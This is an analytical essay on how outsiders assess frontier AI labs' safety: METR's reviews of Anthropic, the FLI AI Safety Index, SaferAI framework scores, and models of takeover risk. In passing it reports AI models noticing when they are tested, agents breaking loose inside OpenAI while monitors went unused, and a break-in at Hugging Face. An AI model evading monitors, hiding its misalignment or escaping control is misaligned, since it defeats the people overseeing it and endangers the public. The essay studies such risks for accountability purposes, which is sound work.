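In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. A central part of its case was a survey of 16 staff who used the model. METR received the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, and some internal data on whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

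The small sample matters more than the missing answer. Even if the other 15 people had been a random sample of the staff and had all said no, up to about 18% of staff could have said yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. The respondents could also have been wrong about their own experience. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

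METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have rejected that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

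### Safe because it is aligned, or because it is weak?

A lab's own reports can contain bad news. In its next Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

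Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. One reason for doubt is that models sometimes notice when researchers are testing them, which METR (2026) had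 raised in March as a possible weakness of Anthropic's alignment results.

It matters a lot why a model is safe, because one that is safe due to weakness will not stay safe as it becomes more capable, though a well-aligned one may. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.05%. If a more capable successor has a 20% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other numbers stay the same, the risk rises to 1%, twenty times as high.

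Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR had not checked whether that report was complete.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

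METR had much better access for its next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

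METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

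In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

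The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but made the threshold sound further away than the private estimate did.

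Readers can't check METR's conclusions. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since rivals would want details of how a lab doubled its pace, and publishing them might speed up the race that worries METR. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

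METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns seem likely to prevent further acceleration, and regrets the redactions there. That is probably the most alarming finding in the assessment, and readers largely have to take it on trust. One remedy would be for a second evaluator to read the same evidence and publish its own estimate. If METR estimated 2 and the other evaluator 1.3, the public would learn that the evidence was inconclusive without seeing the redacted material.

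| Review | What METR saw | Redactions and control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Anthropic's report, survey questions and other non-public material | Anthropic supplied the non-public material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither | Risk low, mainly because the models were limited |
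| November 2026, research speed | Eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Progress about twice as fast as before |

The assessment with the most access also had the most redactions, presumably because METR had seen more sensitive material. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, omitted no important information except where METR said so. Such disclosures don't replace the missing evidence, but they show readers how much of a conclusion they must take on trust.

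### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks conflicts of interest would probably force METR to withdraw if it had to meet the standards for financial auditors.

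The staffing objection is strong because two and a half people were assessing a company with more than 5,500 employees listed on LinkedIn. METR can afford to grow, since it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but it may struggle to find enough experts without ties to the labs.

METR's published criticism is some evidence that friendship has not made it timid. But Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and readers might never have learned that it existed. The published reviews may therefore be more favorable than a full set would be. METR also has no power to stop a release.

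In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An accountant can compare a company's stated cash with its bank balance, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use their judgment, and Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards if that judgment remains opaque. In her view, the redactions in November inconvenienced readers and also kept other researchers from learning how to do such assessments better.

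Outside access can still uncover things a lab has missed. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its search for break-ins had overlooked. The set contained a fourth case, from January, in addition to the three Anthropic had already disclosed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other incidents as serious as those four.

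## The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic examine one company in depth, so they can't show whether the labs as a group are becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure that with the AI Safety Index, a report card it has published four times since December 2024. The leading labs' scores rose until December 2025 and then stalled. Much of the early rise came from one area in which the institute had replaced most of the indicators.

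### How the institute makes the index

The summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. The institute mainly chose developers that had models near the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026 and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so it added the French company Mistral. It compares the companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

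| Area | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety tests, user privacy, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, who makes decisions |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, research on control |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
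| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions, reporting incidents, positions on regulation |

Only the existential safety domain is entirely about extreme risks, so a company can also raise its overall score by protecting users' privacy or watermarking the images its models make.

The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from public sources such as research papers, company policies and news reports. For this edition they also sent the companies 35 questions about matters that labs often keep private, such as whistleblowing rules and how staff use unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

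Seven volunteers from universities and non-profits then graded the evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores to get the overall score. Existential safety and information sharing therefore each make up a sixth of the overall score.

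### A rise, then a stall

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, in 2024. It published two more in 2025, both titled *AI Safety Index*, one in July and the winter edition in December.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 42 | 7 |
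| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 33 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 35 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 37 | 7 |

The average overall score for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose from 1.67 to 2.17 and then 2.35, before slipping to 2.32, a drop too small to mean much. If five reviewers grade an area and one of them lowers a company's grade from B to C, the company's overall score falls by about 0.03, which is as much as OpenAI lost. That loss took OpenAI below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its letter grade makes the decline look larger than it was.

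The jump in the first half of 2025 is larger, but it is hard to interpret because the institute changed what it graded. In December 2024, the area now called information sharing covered matters such as lobbying, testimony to policymakers and leaders' statements about catastrophic risk. By July 2025, the institute had moved lobbying to another area and added new indicators, such as whether a company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions. Anthropic's grade in this area rose from D+ to A-, OpenAI's from D- to B and Google DeepMind's from D to B.

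Those changes added at least 0.3 to each lab's overall score. They account for about two thirds of Anthropic's rise and almost half of OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind's overall score would have fallen without them. Some of the improvement was probably real, since OpenAI had declined to support the first edition but answered the second survey in detail. But how much came from greater openness and how much from the new list of indicators can't be determined from the scores.

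The stall in scores between December 2025 and July 2026 is better evidence than the earlier rise, because the indicators and reviewers changed little between those editions. The institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Six of the seven reviewers in July had also graded the December edition.

xAI and Meta changed much more than the leaders in that half-year. Reviewers criticised xAI for "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and, in the reviewers' view, had begun to engage with frontier risks. The two companies had also swapped places in the survey: xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse. Answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted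 all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on that one would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That is a small part of xAI's loss of 0.52, but almost a third of Meta's gain.

### The area grades

The leaders' flat overall scores hide changes in both directions. This table compares their grades in December 2025 and July 2026:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ |
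| Current harms | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D |
| Governance and accountability | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- |
| Information sharing | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- |

Existential safety is the closest of the six to safety concern as a lab's staff would mean it, and no company has scored above D+ in it in any edition:

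| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | D- | D | F | F |
| July 2025 | D | F | D- | F | F |
| December 2025 | D | D | D | F | F |
| July 2026 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |

OpenAI's score has improved since 2024, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's are back at their 2024 levels. In July 2025 the institute advised every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the human-level or superhuman AI it hoped to build. A year later, the reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three scored above the others only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A lab that can detect deception by its model still needs a way to prevent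 it.

These grades may also be insensitive to progress. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who has graded every edition, said in December 2025 that he wanted proof that the annual risk of losing control was below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. He said companies admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. A lab that reduced its risk from one in ten to one in 10,000 would still be 10,000 times above Russell's limit. If the reviewers grade by a standard like that, a lab could become much safer and still get a D. Outsiders can't tell how strictly Russell or anyone else grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

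### New reviewers and a rising standard

Only Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have graded all four editions. Replacing a reviewer can change a company's score more than anything the leading labs did in the first half of 2026. If five people grade each area and one is replaced by someone a full letter stricter, every company's overall score falls by 0.2. The institute could check for this by publishing a second set of averages from the four permanent reviewers, without revealing anyone's individual grades.

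A standard that rises as models become more capable is harder to correct for. The institute tells reviewers to grade on an absolute scale, but in the first edition it also told them that stronger capabilities probably bring more risk, so industry leaders should meet a higher standard. For this reason, it planned to give smaller companies a bonus of a third of a grade step, then dropped the idea for simplicity.

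The scale can become more demanding even if its wording stays the same. In the first edition, an A for risk assessment required a detailed understanding of all the risks from a company's systems. That was easier to achieve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model reviewers considered in 2024, than for Claude Opus 4.7, which they considered in 2026. A lab that ran the same tests on both could deserve a lower grade the second time. By contrast, a whistleblowing policy that was good in 2024 is about as good in 2026. The overall score therefore combines areas where the standard rises with others where it hardly changes.

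The institute could measure the drift by asking its current panel to regrade some of the 2024 evidence with company and model names removed, although experts might still recognise the models. If evidence graded C in 2024 now received a D, the standard would have risen by about one letter. Other researchers could try this too, because the institute has published the old grading sheets.

### Campaigners as examiners

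The institute campaigns for regulation, and low grades for companies support its case. When the July 2025 edition was published, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that self-regulation wasn't working and that binding safety standards were the only solution. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company that takes catastrophic risk seriously but thinks a prohibition would be a mistake could lose marks for that opinion.

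The institute reduces this problem by leaving the grading to outside experts, selected partly for having no conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence, so a company can point out errors. But the institute still chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. One reviewer, Revanur, runs Encode, which itself campaigns for AI regulation.

This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic deserves a C+ rather than a B, but a weaker reason to doubt that scores have stalled. If the panel is always half a grade too harsh, scores are too low by the same amount in every edition and the trend is unaffected. Bias would distort the trend only if it changed between editions, for instance because the reviewers became angrier with the labs.

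### Marks for documents

A lab can also gain marks by publishing documents without becoming much safer. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and its website lists ways for companies to improve their scores with "relatively modest effort". In July 2025, it advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By the summer of 2026, only Anthropic had done so, so the pressure seems fairly weak even for an easy task.

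The design partly guards against empty documents. The grades for risk assessment depend on tests companies have carried out, and the grades for current harms depend on test results and reported incidents. Reviewers also compare whistleblowing policies with what happened to people who spoke up. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. However, the institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

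Anthropic's grade for its safety framework shows the limits of this design. The grade rose from C+ to B- in the edition after the company withdrew its promise to pause even if other companies did not. One reviewer wrote that the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework, including outside review of its risk reports. If the grade is meant to measure how firmly a framework restrains a company, it should have fallen.

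### A second scoring of the frameworks

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI published a score, supporting quotations and its reasoning for each company on every criterion, so readers can dispute individual judgments, which they can't do with the index's confidential grades.

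Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
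| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic could have raised its score from 34% to 54% by copying its competitors' practices. The labs still had feasible improvements to make when their index scores stalled. The gap was largest in governance, where companies could borrow methods that other industries have used for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard to tell when a lab has accepted too much.

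Both assessments put Anthropic at or near the top, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they aren't fully independent. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers do the grading. The two differ a lot on how good the best frameworks are. The index gave Anthropic's framework a C+ in the same month that SaferAI gave it 34%. SaferAI compared the frameworks with practice in industries that have managed serious risks for much longer, so its scale was probably stricter.

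SaferAI's scores depend on documents even more than the index does. But its researchers compared earlier and later versions of some frameworks and found that several commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. This is evidence that the labs' written promises were not improving steadily, even before Anthropic's revision in February 2026.

### What a flat score means

The last two editions covered evidence up to 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, almost seven months apart. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held over that period, the length of tasks that AI could complete grew almost fourfold.

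If the reviewers applied the same standard in both editions, a flat score means the labs took about the same precautions with much more capable models. Suppose a lab's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a month and its monitors stop 90% of them, so 10 succeed. If more capable agents attempt 400 and the monitors still stop 90%, 40 succeed, four times as many as before.

If the reviewers raised their standard as the models became more capable, a flat score is better news. It means that the labs did considerably more safety work and that their precautions improved about as fast as the danger grew.

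The first reading fits the panel's comments better. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers concluded that companies had not kept pace with the rising stakes and in several respects were moving backward. Given that conclusion, they should have scored the leaders clearly lower if they had fully raised their standard to match the new models. They probably raised it a little or not at all, in which case the risk is growing even though the labs' grades are stable.

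Concern inside the labs could have grown while the score stayed flat, because worried employees may not yet have changed what their companies do. The summer edition's evidence also ended before the break-in at Hugging Face, the July petition and the training pauses. In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed that edition as its latest, so the next one will be the first to cover these events. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators employee-like access and spent more on monitoring their own agents. If their grades for existential safety are still D+ in the next edition, either the new measures did little to reduce the risk of losing control, or the reviewers' standard is too high for such measures to raise a grade.

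## Whether more concern raises the odds of a good outcome

Grades for labs' precautions don't show how much those precautions reduce the risk. Any estimate of that has to start from two judgments: how much effort people will make to keep AI safe, and how dangerous AI will be at each level of effort. They combine in a simple formula:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(level) × P(catastrophe | level)

To calculate the overall chance of catastrophe, we multiply the chance that the world ends up at each level of effort by the chance of catastrophe at that level, then add the results. More concern can lower the total by making safer levels more likely or by making a given level less dangerous.

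### Five levels of effort

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated both sets of numbers in *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025). His levels run from Plan A, with the most time and political will for safety work, to Plan E, with the least. The catastrophe in question is a takeover by misaligned AI. Charbel Raphael, an AI safety researcher, put the estimates in a table and calculated a total risk of 38.15%. The last column here shows how much of that total comes from each level:

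| Level | Takeover risk at this level | Chance of this level | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 7% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Plan B | 13% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Plan C | 20% | 25% | 13.1% |
| Plan D | 45% | 45% | 53.1% |
| Plan E | 75% | 15% | 29.5% |

Plans D and E account for more than four fifths of the total risk, so concern helps most if it makes those two less likely. Moving 10 points of probability from E to D would lower the total by 3 points, and from D to C by 2.5. The same shift from C to B would lower it by only 0.7 points, and from B to A by 0.6. If Greenblatt is right, making a careless lab somewhat worried is much more useful than making a careful lab more worried.

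These calculations assume that effort causes the whole difference in risk between levels. But the world might reach Plan A only after a frightening accident, or only if governments were unusually competent, and either could reduce risk in other ways. Moving an otherwise unchanged world from Plan D to Plan A might therefore reduce risk by less than the 38 points in the table.

Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify, and compares this with several alternatives. The plans in *AI 2040* have similar letters to Greenblatt's levels but different definitions, so I will use their names. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, collects five authors' odds for each plan, along with Eli Lifland's estimates of how it would turn out if the United States attempted it from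 early 2029:

| Plan | Authors' odds | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 3–15% | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| Sabotage China and spend the extra time on safety | 8–15% | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| The leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
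| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Takeoff here means the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but was confident that the verified slowdown is much better than the alternatives he scored.

Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 28% even with a verified slowdown, while Greenblatt puts it at 7% in his best case. Their definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a fourfold gap. The two worked on the same scenario and evidently agree on which plan is best, but they disagree widely about how safe it would be.

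The last column matters too, because avoiding a takeover is not enough for a good outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, also worries that a few companies could gain control of both the economy and the values of the AI systems that are part of it. A lab could worry a lot about losing control of its models but do little about the power it would have if it kept control.

### What Kokotajlo learned from the petition

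Kokotajlo revised his odds on the day lab employees published their petition for tools to pace AI. Mowshowitz described him as substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo called the numbers guesses and said the petition was the main reason for the update, but that he had also included other evidence from the previous two months.

Kokotajlo was pessimistic earlier. In the 80,000 Hours episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded on 27–28 July, he put the chance of something like the verified slowdown at 5–20%, and the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happened. If a more hopeful view of people's choices moved 10 points of probability from racing to a verified slowdown, the chance of avoiding takeover would rise by 4.7 points, using Lifland's outcomes.

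But the petition would not necessarily have caused that gain. Mowshowitz wrote that the petition raised his own hopes both through its impact and as evidence that such a text could get so much support. He presumed that Kokotajlo's update was a similar mixture. Only the impact is a change the petition caused. The signers already held their views, so an observer who learned of them was correcting a mistake about the labs.

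Suppose an observer thinks lab staff are equally likely to be receptive to a slowdown or hostile to it, and puts the chance of one at 20% if they are receptive and 4% if they are hostile. The overall estimate is then 12%. If the observer learns from the petition that staff are receptive, the estimate rises to 20%. If the petition also persuades a few politicians, it might rise to 22%. Of that 10-point increase, 8 points come from learning what staff already thought, and only 2 come from the petition making a slowdown more likely. Someone deciding whether to organise another petition should care about the 2 points, because everyone already knows from the first one that staff are receptive.

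Concern can rise while the odds of a good outcome get worse. The break-in at Hugging Face gave staff good reason to worry, but it was also evidence that OpenAI had less control over its models than people had thought. Someone could reasonably have become more pessimistic about the outcome that month, even while growing more hopeful about the political response.

### A model in which safety work halves the risk

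Gan tries to calculate what extra safety work would achieve. His model starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. In this model, if the lab goes at full speed, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during the 18-month takeoff is 75%.

In the model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each addition lowers all later risk by the same proportion. With safety research at its starting share of compute, the lab learns enough to halve the risk about every eight months. More safety compute speeds this up, with diminishing returns.

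Gan then supposes that a regulator can move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50% of compute, so no model is delayed. If safety research gets a constant share, it can get up to 14.8% of compute, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%.

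It falls further, to 51%, if the regulator gives safety more compute at the start and less later. Under the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of the lab's compute and is back to 5% by the time the lab is halfway to its final level of capability. Starting early helps because knowledge gained then reduces almost all of the risk still to come, and because customers lose less when the regulator takes compute while the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. In this model, a lab that waits until its models are frightening before it spends heavily on safety wastes much of the money.

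Gan repeats the calculation for people who think the risk is lower. If it starts at 25%, the same kind of schedule lowers it to 14%. Comparing this 11-point fall with the 24-point fall in the first calculation is misleading, because a risk of 25% has less room to fall.

Cumulative hazard is a better measure. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − *p*). It adds up the danger over the whole period, so halving the danger at every moment halves the cumulative hazard, whatever the starting value of *p*.

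| Risk at full speed | Risk with extra safety work | Points saved | Cumulative hazard | Reduction in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 | 1.386 → 0.714 | 48.5% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 | 0.288 → 0.148 | 48.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 0.105 → 0.054 | 48.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 0.051 → 0.026 | 48.4% |

Safety work removes just under half of the danger in every row, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree on how effective the work is while disagreeing widely about how safe we would be afterwards.

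However, the four rows agree because Gan built the same proportional cut in hazard into all of them, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. He had to decide how much safety research teaches people, and he inferred it from an example by the AI Futures Project in which a strict safety regime cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start. For someone who starts at a 25% risk, he assumes the pause would cut the hazard by the same proportion, which lowers the risk to 10%. He says the figures show what the judgments in the example imply and "are not estimates".

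Several other assumptions also help produce the halving. One is that knowledge about today's models stays just as useful for much stronger ones. Another is that half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute. A third is that the danger ends as soon as AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. The model also includes only one lab, which obeys the regulator, and represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on how far that lab can fall behind schedule.

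The model's results depend heavily on its assumption about when the danger ends. Gan tested constant shares of compute against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In a version where the danger continues after the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe stays above 99% even with the extra safety work. I would trust the model's case for starting early more than its estimate that the risk halves.

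In Gan's model, more effort keeps lowering the risk, but even under the favourable assumptions, no amount Gan tried makes AI safe for someone who starts from a risk of 75%. If customers gave up 34.5% of their service instead of 11.5%, the best schedule that reduces only customers' service would lower the risk from 75% to 36%. If they gave up 69% and the regulator could also cut capability research, the risk would still be 21% in Gan's main case.

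### Does effort below a threshold count?

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubt that this kind of effort helps much. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up their position. If nobody can align a superintelligence with anything like current methods, a lab that works twice as hard on those methods will still fail.

If a safety plan works only when several conditions all hold, meeting most of them is little better than meeting half. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* applies this argument to Google's safety plan of April 2025. It lists eight of the conditions the plan depends on and notes that the plan fails if any one of them fails.

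If a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold, and each has an 80% chance, the plan has a 17% chance of working. Raising one condition from 80% to 90% brings that to 19%, while raising all eight brings it to 43%. If one of the conditions is impossible, improving the other seven doesn't help. So a lab could make progress on most of its safety work and still be about as likely to fail.

Yudkowsky wrote a test of this kind in 2017 and published it in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. It asks whether a project has:

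- leaders whom people can trust with the decisions
- the ability to keep dangerous research results private
- security strong enough to prevent theft
- a real commitment to the common good
- people who understand how alignment could fail and will reject schemes that won't work
- enough resources to stay at the frontier

The test grades each dimension on a scale that starts at token effort and puts "adequate" well above "improving". A high grade on one dimension doesn't make up for a low grade on another.

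The leading labs clearly have the resources. Security is much more doubtful, since RAND thought protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. On alignment, Evan Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. On this test, more concern among staff might improve a lab's grades for commitment and understanding without making the lab adequate.

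The break-in at Hugging Face shows how one missing piece can make the others ineffective. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI two months before the break-in. Staff had noticed, but the company wasn't running its monitors on the tests where they were needed.

But if every lab fails the adequacy test, we can't use it to see which lab is closest to passing or whether any has moved closer. The test also depends on Yudkowsky's judgment of what counts as adequate, and nobody has seen a project pass it and then build superintelligence safely. It is good for finding a lab's worst gap, but it can't show that smaller gaps are equally fatal.

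Soares also thinks some efforts could help. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that the verified slowdown would work as written, because people who work with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down frontier development, which he believes "has a shot". On his view, concern raises the odds if it makes governments willing to stop development, but does little if it only leads labs to do more safety research while they continue.

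### Why small gains may still matter

In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022), Yudkowsky proposed valuing small gains by measuring progress in humanity's log-odds of survival. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On this scale, every doubling of the odds counts equally.

Suppose humanity starts with a 1% chance of survival, or odds of 1 to 99, and each improvement doubles the odds. The first improvement raises the chance of survival to about 2%. After six it is 39%, the seventh adds 17 points, and after ten it is 91%. Someone who looked only at percentages would dismiss the first few improvements and praise the seventh, although they all contributed equally to the result.

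The gradual view and the threshold view can therefore describe the same curve, which is nearly flat at first and then steep. The disagreement is about where we are on it and whether the later improvements will come. If they never do, the first one was worth a single percentage point. (That is still 80 million lives in expectation, if the alternative is that everyone dies.)

Small gains are also worthwhile when the threshold for success is uncertain. Safety researchers might need some fixed amount of extra time, with anything less being useless. If that amount is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years, each extra year adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who is 80% sure Soares is right that extra years of alignment research won't help should still expect each year to add 2 percentage points.

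Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. He thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if humans did the research alone, but he is more hopeful about a decade with help from huge numbers of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers. He is pessimistic partly because a misaligned system may hide its failures until it is too late to correct them, so researchers can't simply test, fix and repeat. If he is right, a few months' delay would be useful mainly as a first step towards a longer one.

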